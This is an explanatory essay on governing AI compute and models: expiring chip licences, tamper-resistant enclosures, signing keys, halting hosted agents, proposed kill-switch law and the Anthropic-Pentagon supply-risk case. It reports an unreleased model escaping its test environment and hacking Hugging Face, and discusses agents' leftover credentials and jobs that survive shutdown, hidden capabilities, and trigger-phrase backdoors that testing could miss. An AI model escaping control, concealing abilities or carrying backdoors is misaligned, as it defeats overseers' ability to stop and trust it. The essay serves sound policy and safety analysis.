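If the message never arrives, the chip keeps running. Forzani also tried hiding the message in ordinary-looking sentences that only a language model could decode. This might make the message harder to filter out, but Forzani found that statistical analysis could identify the sentences. A smuggler has a reason to block the message, while a data-centre operator trying to stop a misbehaving model does not. A chip meant to guard against both smuggling and misbehaving models would therefore need a stop command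 for speed and an expiring licence in case the command did not get through.

### How long should a licence last?

Suppose a licence lasts T days and the chip renews it every r days, each time resetting the remaining period to T. If renewals stop, the chip keeps working for t days, where

T − r ≤ t ≤ T

With a seven-day licence renewed daily, a chip keeps running for six to seven days after renewals stop. If the authority revokes permission just after a renewal, the chip runs for another seven days. If a cable breaks just before a renewal is due, the chip has six days left, so its owner can count on it running through an outage of about six days.

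| Licence length (T) | Renewed every (r) | Longest wait for revocation | Outage always tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 hour | 1 day | 23 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 7 days | 6 days | 7 days | 1 day |
| 180 days | 30 days | 180 days | 150 days |

Renewing licences more often helps chips keep working through outages but does not speed up revocation. To revoke permission within a day, the authority must issue one-day licences, and a two-day network failure would then stop every chip it affected. The authority could vary the length by customer, for example by giving a hospital 30-day licences and an unfamiliar distributor one-day licences, which would help as long as the hospital's chips stayed there.

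The formula assumes that a renewal replaces the old licence, but in Petrie's 2025 design each licence adds to the remaining allowance. A chip that received a week's allowance every day for 30 days, and used one day's worth each day, would have 180 days' allowance left. The authoriser could instead add only one day's allowance at each renewal after the first. But an owner could then falsely report a restart to get another full week, so a maximum allowance built into each block would be safer.

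The allowance is also measured in operations rather than days, so a chip running at half its normal workload would take 14 days to use a week's allowance. This limits how much computing an owner can do after revocation, but not when it ends.

### After a power cut

A restart can remove the whole six-day margin, because the blocks in the 2025 design set their allowance to zero whenever the chip powers on. Suppose a flood cuts both the electricity and the network at a data centre whose chips renewed their licences an hour earlier. When the generators restore power, the chips have no allowance and cannot request one, so they stay idle until the connection returns, although their owner has done nothing wrong. Backup batteries would prevent this if they kept the chips running until the generators started, but they would not help with a crash or a repair that required a restart.

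The owner cannot prepare for a restart by storing a spare licence, because each licence works for only one random number and the block generates a new number when it restarts. In Petrie's 2024 design, a restart erases only the licence in use, and unused licences stay in the chip's memory. An owner with two spares could restart twice without contacting anyone. But this slows revocation, since two spare seven-day licences could keep a chip running for another 14 days after the current one expired.

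Clearing the allowance when a chip loses power helps against theft, because a thief has to unplug the chip to move it. If the allowance survived a power cut, the thief could use what was left, and the chip would need memory that an owner could not rewrite to restore an old balance.

For network failures, Petrie suggests satellite links or carrying the random numbers and licences on storage devices. Either would work after a flood, though sending a storage device by courier might take a day. Another of Petrie's designs replaces the random number with the block's identity and a counter, mainly to avoid relying on a random number generator. Because the next value is predictable, an authoriser could sign one reserve licence in advance for use after a restart. This would solve the problem for one power cut, but it would add one licence period to the longest wait for revocation.

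Restarting many chips at once could also overwhelm the authoriser. If 100,000 chips restarted together and each had 10,000 blocks, they would need a billion signed licences. At 100,000 signatures a second, the last licence would arrive almost three hours later. Waymo's remote assistants faced a similar surge of requests during the San Francisco blackout.

Ansari describes a version of offline licensing, from the research organisation RAND, in which an unlicensed chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping completely. That might let an engineer diagnose a fault or save some work, but a service that needs even a tenth of the chip's speed would still be down.

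### FlexHEG and the landmark that does not answer

FlexHEG (*flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*) puts the control beside the AI chip instead of throughout it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the *guarantee processor*. All data entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, which can check what the chip is doing and block it. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses.

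The guarantee processor can apply more detailed rules than an on-off switch. It might, for instance, require a licence only for very large training runs. It could also block the chip unless its owner installed a firmware update about every three months, so that each update would act as an expiring licence.

One possible rule restricts where a chip can operate. The chip contacts a landmark server and uses the delay in the reply to calculate the maximum distance between them. If the chip cannot show that it is in a permitted area, it switches to a restricted mode. A missing reply has the same effect, so whoever runs the landmark servers can restrict chips by not answering them. If each request identifies the chip, the operator can ignore one company's chips and answer everyone else's, and that company's chips would lose their full functions without having moved.

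Petrie and colleagues suggest sending the requests anonymously, so that the operator cannot tell which ones to ignore. But they acknowledge that an operator could refuse to answer any device that did not identify itself. Anonymity would also not help if the operator switched off the landmark, cutting off every chip in the area.

Another remedy is to let each device accept landmarks run by several states. If one state's landmark stopped responding, a chip could use another's. However, if a chip needed only one response, any one of those states could undermine the restriction by putting a copy of its landmark's secret key in a server at a smuggler's data centre, where nearby chips would pass the check. Requiring responses from two states' landmarks would make this harder, but would let either state block a chip that had only those two landmarks within range.

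A *baseline ruleset*, which defines work that a device can always do even without a licence or a successful location check, would limit the damage from any refusal. Petrie and colleagues suggest allowing work on small groups of chips with slow outside connections, or with models that the authorities have approved as safe. A company running an approved model could continue serving its customers while it disputed the refusal, but it could not train a new model.

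However, these permissions would be hard to withdraw. If researchers found a dangerous use for a model a year after its approval, the chips could still run the model. A bug in the baseline rules would also be hard to fix, because owners could decline the update and keep their existing permissions.

### Physical tampering

The owner of a licensed chip can tamper with it in a laboratory, using a focused beam of charged particles to cut and rebuild tiny wires, or a laser or sudden voltage change to make a circuit skip a step. Petrie designed the 2025 blocks mainly to resist a secret, non-state project with a budget of $1 billion trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. Resisting a national government is a more ambitious goal.

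Petrie's main reply is that each chip would have so many blocks that an attacker would need to make thousands of precise edits to it. The smallest features on modern AI chips are also too fine for most common editing tools to resolve. Designers can place the licence circuit beside the logic it controls, so that a careless cut breaks both. They can also make the blocks run their checks at slightly different times, so that a single laser pulse or voltage change would not defeat them all.

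FlexHEG relies more on its enclosure. Ansari points out that one guarantee processor is easier to protect physically than thousands of exposed blocks, but creates a single point of failure. The delay the processor would add to the chip's communications is also unknown.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) doubt that security features inside AI chips will withstand determined attackers. They examine six layers of evidence that countries could use to check each other's compliance, from on-chip features to whistleblowers, and find "severe, unsolved hardware security challenges" in the on-chip layer. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's protected-computing technologies. Hardware security has made some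 progress, though. For example, iPhones are much harder to unlock than they were a decade ago.

Chipmakers have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security, and they usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip's circuits once it has left the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The evidence of security failures comes from other products, because nobody has built Petrie's blocks for researchers to attack. The blocks would be much simpler than the features that failed, which should help, but chipmakers would still have to get the design right before manufacture.

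A rival government may also worry that the manufacturer could leave a secret way around the licence. Petrie recommends taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. If an attacker had altered 10,000 chips in a production run of a million, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would still have to recognise the alteration among billions of transistors.

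Baker and colleagues instead propose separating the AI chip from the device that checks it. Engineers could then make the checking device simple and slow, and replace it without replacing the expensive chip. But the owner could disconnect the device, so it would need an enclosure or inspections to keep it in place.

### Stolen and destroyed signing keys

An attacker who steals the authoriser's secret key can sign unlimited licences without touching the chips, and every block that accepts that key will treat them as genuine. Nvidia makes a related objection in *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware*, arguing that kill switches create single points of failure.

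The 2025 blocks store only the authoriser's public key, so taking a chip apart reveals no secret. The key is part of the circuit, so neither the chip's owner nor the authoriser can replace it. If the matching private key were stolen, chips already in use would accept authorisations signed with it for as long as they worked. The firmware design stores the regulator's public key in an update that the manufacturer could change, but this makes the manufacturer's own signing key another target.

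Petrie proposes using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a stolen key would unlock only one batch. The authoriser would keep the keys in specialised secure hardware and require several independent parties to cooperate in signing.

Destroying the keys has the opposite effect. Nobody can renew any licence, and all the chips stop for good once their allowances run out. The authoriser can guard against this with encrypted backups in different places, but each complete copy also gives a thief another target. Splitting the signing power reduces this conflict. If any k of n key holders can issue a licence, an attacker needs to

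- steal k keys to forge licences
- destroy n − k + 1 keys to prevent all renewals.

Foster (2025), in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, gives the example of six countries, any four of which can issue a licence. An attacker would have to steal four keys to forge a licence, or destroy three to stop renewals. If any two countries could issue a licence, an attacker would need to steal only two keys to forge one, but would have to destroy five to stop renewals.

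### When the signature method itself fails

A large enough quantum computer could break ECDSA, and other weaknesses may be found sooner. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026), the two companies reported that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so the statement does not show whether the weaknesses affect ECDSA. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

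If someone found a practical way to forge ECDSA signatures, they could sign licences without stealing the secret key. Splitting the key among six countries would not prevent this, and neither would having 10,000 blocks if they all used ECDSA. Lawful owners' chips would keep working, but the authority could no longer stop chips held by anyone else.

A website can replace a weak signature method through a software update, but a circuit built for one method can't be changed this way, and Ansari notes that the usual remedy is to replace the hardware. Petrie's calculations assume that chips stay in use for five years, so the method has to remain secure from the end of the design process through manufacturing and those five years of use. The firmware version could switch methods more easily, unless the weakness also affected the permanent start-up code that checks whether an update is genuine.

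Petrie anticipates this risk and recommends mixing cryptographic methods on the same chip, including some that resist quantum computers. If 1,000 of the 10,000 blocks used a second method, an attacker who could forge ECDSA signatures would still have to defeat those 1,000.

One of Petrie's variants uses no cryptography. The block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence must reveal the 50 bits the block requests. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half of the bits and have to guess about 25 of the next 50. Trying all 2²⁵ (about 34 million) possibilities would take just over a year with a one-second delay per attempt. Frequent restarts would weaken this protection, since every extra licence reveals more of the secret.

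### Who controls the renewals

The rightful authoriser can misuse its power even if nobody steals a key or breaks the cryptography. A government could let a foreign company's licences lapse to win a trade dispute, and the company's data centres would stop within days. *Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the signing key is in effect the governing authority. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept another country having that power over their computers.

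Baker and colleagues discuss requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. With expiring licences, a chip stops unless its licence is renewed, so it matters how many parties must approve the renewal. If all six countries in Foster's example had to sign each renewal, any one of them could shut down every chip by not signing. Under the four-out-of-six rule, three would have to refuse. Requiring fewer signatures would make chips even harder to stop, but it would also make it easier for a small group of countries to protect a company that was breaking the rules.

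Another option from Baker and colleagues lets a country issue its own licences while a rival watches. A small, known set of the country's chips would handle all licence approvals, and the rival would monitor every message to and from them. The rival would notice if a secret data centre renewed its licences, but could not veto the renewal. The rival might try to sabotage the approving chips, so the country would need backups in secure places. Two distrustful governments may find this arrangement easier to accept because it provides evidence without allowing remote shutdown.

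### Foster's plan for operating licences

Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a former physicist, wants American law to require expiring licences. In November 2026, he announced plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced AI chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). A chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. Infobae notes that the Chip Security Act, which Foster also sponsors, would help officials find diverted chips but not disable them.

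Foster also said that Nvidia's representatives had privately agreed they could implement the Act's measures, though they never put this in writing. Their reported answer concerned tracking chips, so it is not evidence that Nvidia could build a secure licensing system or would want to.

As Foster described it in the 2025 talk, the chip would check for a valid licence when it started, using a protected clock that Foster says Nvidia's modules already contain. Owners might renew every six months and report what they were doing with their chips. If a company stopped reporting, the authorities could raise the matter at its next renewal. Foster hopes the conditions for getting a licence would give international meetings on AI safety something concrete to negotiate.

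A six-month licence stored on the chip would avoid the restart problem by letting the chip restart without a connection. But revocation could take six months, long enough for a smuggler to do a lot of computing. It could take even longer if the chip checked its licence only at start-up, because a server that nobody restarted would keep running after the licence expired. Owners would also need to renew early, because a chip whose licence expired during a network outage could not restart. Renewing a month ahead would give them 30 days to restore the connection.

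Foster also found that Nvidia's public documents seemed inconsistent about whether its chips have a debugging mode that bypasses the start-up check. An owner with access to such a mode could load firmware that does not enforce the licence, so Foster wants exported chips not to have one.

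## Switching off a model after delivery

A licence check in every AI chip could stop a model wherever it ran, but nobody sells such chips. For now, only whoever controls the computers a model runs on can switch it off. That may be the developer, a customer with a copy on an isolated network, or, if the developer has published the weights, anyone who has downloaded them.

| Where the model runs | Who can stop a running copy | What the developer can still do |
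|---|---|---|
| On servers the developer owns or rents | The developer, or the company that owns the servers | Stop, slow or change the model for every customer |
| On a customer's isolated network | The customer, or a contractor running the servers | Withhold or change the next version |
| On the computers of people who downloaded it | Each person who runs a copy | Stop offering the download |

### Stopping a hosted model

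A hosted model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time, and the server can stop it at any point. If the model only answers questions, the developer can shut it down by blocking new requests and ending current sessions.

Agents are harder to stop because they also act on other computers. An agent that handles a company's invoices may hold credentials for the company's email, accounts and bank. A program the agent has already started can keep using these credentials after the model stops, so someone has to cancel them too.

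Cancellation may not take effect at once, because some services accept a signed credential until it expires, without checking with the issuer. If the issuer creates a one-hour credential at 10:00 and cancels it at 10:05, such a service will accept it for another 55 minutes. A five-minute credential would shorten the delay, but it has the same drawback as a short chip licence if the issuer goes offline. An agent with permission to create credentials may also have made extra ones, so the operator needs a list of every credential issued to or by the agent.

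The operator also has to stop the agent's jobs. Data centres often use scheduling software that restarts a job if it ends unexpectedly, so the operator must cancel the job as well as stop the program running it. The operator must separately stop any work the agent has started on other machines. For example, if the agent has started a script that emails 50,000 people from a customer's server, the emails will keep going out after the model has stopped.

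Stopping a system immediately can itself cause damage. A robotaxi might stop in a traffic lane, or an agent moving a database might be cut off after deleting some of the old records but before finishing the new copy. It may be safer to let the system finish its current step and block the next one, unless the current step is the dangerous one.

Even a fast halt leaves time for damage. If a central system took up to 35 seconds to stop a job's model output after a halt order, an agent taking two actions a second could take 70 more in that time, and a thousand such agents could take 70,000. Cancelling credentials and stopping programs elsewhere could take longer.

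Deciding to halt a model can take longer than halting it. In August 2026, OpenAI said it expects teams to pause a training run or test that sets off its automated monitoring if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If a team took the full 30 minutes and the halt then took 35 seconds, the decision would account for 98% of the total time. Pausing sooner would mean more interruptions from false alarms, but pausing an experiment does much less harm than pausing a service that hospitals rely on.

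### The AI Kill Switch Act

According to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from its test environment in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a large website for sharing AI models. US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, cited the breach in support of a bill to make sure that someone can stop such a model.

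A bill introduced by Representatives Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system capable of catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

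According to FindLaw, the government could act if it determined that a system was trying to hide its true capabilities or evade a shutdown, or if an AI's actions had caused at least ten deaths or more than $100 million in damage. Deaths and damage are easier to establish, but an order based on them would come after the harm. Concealment could justify an earlier order, but officials would have to show that a model was hiding an ability and had not simply failed a test.

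The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is still a proposal. Its official record lists it as H.R. 9917, introduced on 23 July.

TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raises the concern that shutting down these models could disrupt businesses that rely on them. A full shutdown would stop harmless uses as well as dangerous ones. A slowdown order would help if it could target the dangerous activity, for example by cutting off a model's access to outside tools while still letting it answer questions.

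The problem is worse for users abroad. Suppose a hospital in Manchester uses an American-hosted model to sort referrals. If Homeland Security shut the model down everywhere, the hospital would lose it at the same time as a hospital in Ohio, although the bill's sponsors describe no role for the British government in the decision. The developer could also withdraw the service for commercial reasons. The hospital could keep a second supplier ready, but this would give little protection if that supplier were also American and covered by the order. A copy on British servers, under British control, would keep running even if the American order were justified.

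### What the Pentagon feared

The US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) has had a similar worry about an American supplier. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the department used *Claude Gov*, a version for national-security work, through Anthropic's partners. The terms of use prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

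In the autumn of 2025 the Department of War asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to accept. It refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two separate laws. The department then ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

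Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, made the technical case for the designation in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also raised the possibility of hidden back doors, and of Claude getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

Michael noted that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the court record identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The executive's question made Michael doubt whether the company would keep its software working. Before the designation, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company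 did not object to that use.

Michael also accused Anthropic of wanting an "approval role" in operations. In a later declaration, he traced this to a December 2025 meeting at which Anthropic's leaders reportedly said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Waiting for a company's approval could be a serious problem in combat. But Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms, so an officer who didn't call would have broken the contract but could still have used Claude.

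### What Anthropic can reach

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in Washington on 22 April, states that the company has no access to Claude once it is running on a partner's platform. Anthropic cannot see how the department is using the model or run any software that monitors it. The company can influence Claude's behaviour only before the government puts a version into service.

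The government did not rebut this evidence in the parallel case in California. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Anthropic's role as handing the model to the department or its main contractor. The company cannot log in to a delivered copy, alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. Claude Gov includes a program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block an answer. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

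Running a delivered model also doesn't change it, because the computer reads the weights without rewriting them. Many programs download small updates from their makers, but Anthropic has to train a new version of Claude to replace the old one completely. The department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. They could also detect tampering by computing a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved file and checking it again later, because changing even one weight would alter the fingerprint.

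The evidence covers only Anthropic's access. A cloud provider or contractor that runs the servers can presumably stop Claude by ending the program, so a department worried about losing the model in battle needs assurances from those companies too.

Without a connection to Claude, Anthropic could disable it in the middle of an operation only by planting a fault before delivery. It might, for example, train the model to give wrong answers whenever a certain phrase appeared. Ordinary testing could miss this. If the phrase appeared in one prompt in 100,000 and testers tried 10,000 typical prompts, they would have about a 10% chance of encountering it. This risk applies to any supplier's model, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic had planted anything.

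Claude could also refuse a task during an operation without anyone sabotaging it, because it is trained to decline some requests. In 2025 it refused some prompts from researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who were using the commercial model instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, but a soldier who met an unexpected refusal in combat might not have time for that. Testing with realistic military prompts should find most such refusals in advance, and it is easier than finding a secret phrase because the testers know which tasks matter.

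### Control over the next version

If Anthropic refused to supply another version of Claude, the department's existing copies would keep working but gradually become outdated. An old model might remain good at translating documents for years, while one used to find software flaws could fall behind attackers' newer models within months.

Anthropic could also supply a new version that refused more requests. The department could test it, reject it and keep the old one, so it would not suddenly lose the service. But it would then have to go without the new version's improvements.

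The department could prepare for either problem by keeping approved versions in storage, testing a second supplier's model, and requiring notice before support ends. The 180 days it allowed for removing Claude give a rough idea of how much notice it would need. These measures would not help if a supplier could switch the model off in seconds.

### Two courts, two laws

On 27 August 2026, the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national-security system. The judge found that the government had backed away from its claim about back-door access and now relied mainly on distrust of the company. She concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and she set aside the supply chain risk designation.

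The government's own conduct also counted against it. Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude, which would have treated the company as essential to national security. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one, applying a broader law from 2018. The majority read this law as covering the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design", as quoted in Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

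The majority did not base this result on a remote switch. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot rely on models that "remain trapped in amber". According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court also accepted the earlier refusals as evidence and found the department's concern about loss of life reasonable.

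Control over future versions is a real power, as the majority said, but every company that trains its own models has it, and the ruling gives little help in deciding when it becomes a security threat. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that the law was aimed at deliberate subversion and deception, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and risking the same label.

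Anthropic had also argued that the department should have tried something less drastic, such as cancelling particular contracts or limiting the ban to projects connected with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every main contractor.

The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it on department work. It does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

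On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the government. Three cases are a small sample, and the September decision remains the latest ruling on the designation.

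### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up even the power Anthropic has over a delivered copy, because the developer doesn't know who has copies. Someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection can download a 140-gigabyte model in about 19 minutes and keep it on a portable drive.

Deleting the download page stops new downloads from that page but does nothing to existing copies. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99% of them delete it, 100 people still have copies, and any of them can put the file back online. The developer could include code that checks for permission before the model runs, but a user can remove that code, just as someone with a stolen robot can remove its software gates.

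Withdrawing a model after publishing its weights still has some effect. The developer can end support, and law-abiding companies may stop using the model if its licence no longer allows it. Cloud providers can refuse to run it, although they may not recognise an altered copy. None of this stops a criminal with a suitable computer. If the developer discovers that the model gives useful help with a serious crime, it can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch. A cautious developer would therefore host a model first, while it can still withdraw it, and publish the weights only after seeing how people use and misuse it.

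Permanence is also the main reason many honest users want their own copy of a model. A hospital with its own copy can keep working if the developer goes bankrupt, raises its prices or receives a shutdown order from a foreign government. But the hospital needs its own computers and staff, and has to find and fix problems without the developer.

### Protection and leverage

The power to stop a model protects people other than its user. If a criminal uses a hosted model to attack a bank, the developer can close the account, and if the model itself starts attacking computers, the developer can shut it down. Anthropic cannot do either with Claude Gov. It also could not see whether the department was using the model for mass surveillance, which Anthropic's terms prohibited, so those terms depended on the department's good faith. People who fear misuse by governments may see this as a serious gap,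 while the department sees it as necessary for a dependable military system.

The power to switch off a model after delivery also gives its holder leverage over anyone who depends on the model. A developer could threaten to cut off a customer during a price dispute, or a government could order the developer to cut off a rival country. The more work the customer has built around the model, the more it may concede to keep access.

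In the Anthropic dispute, the government had considerable leverage over the supplier too. On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The agency that buys technology for the government suspended access to Claude on its shared AI service that day, and the Treasury had lost access by the end of the following week. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. But the military had up to six months to replace Claude, and Hegseth said Anthropic would keep providing it in the meantime. Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help with the transition.

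At the appeal hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer argued that a government unhappy with a model can simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That works best before the customer depends on the model. A customer that already depends on it needs time to replace it, which a contract could provide by requiring several months' notice before a commercial withdrawal. The contract would also need an emergency exception, because a dangerous model might have to stop within seconds. The two sides would have to agree on who could declare an emergency, since a supplier could otherwise use the exception to avoid giving notice.

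The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain a shutdown capability. If that duty covered every copy of a model, including those outside the developer's servers, a developer could not legally publish weights. The developer would also need a way to stop copies on military networks, which is the power the Pentagon feared Anthropic had.
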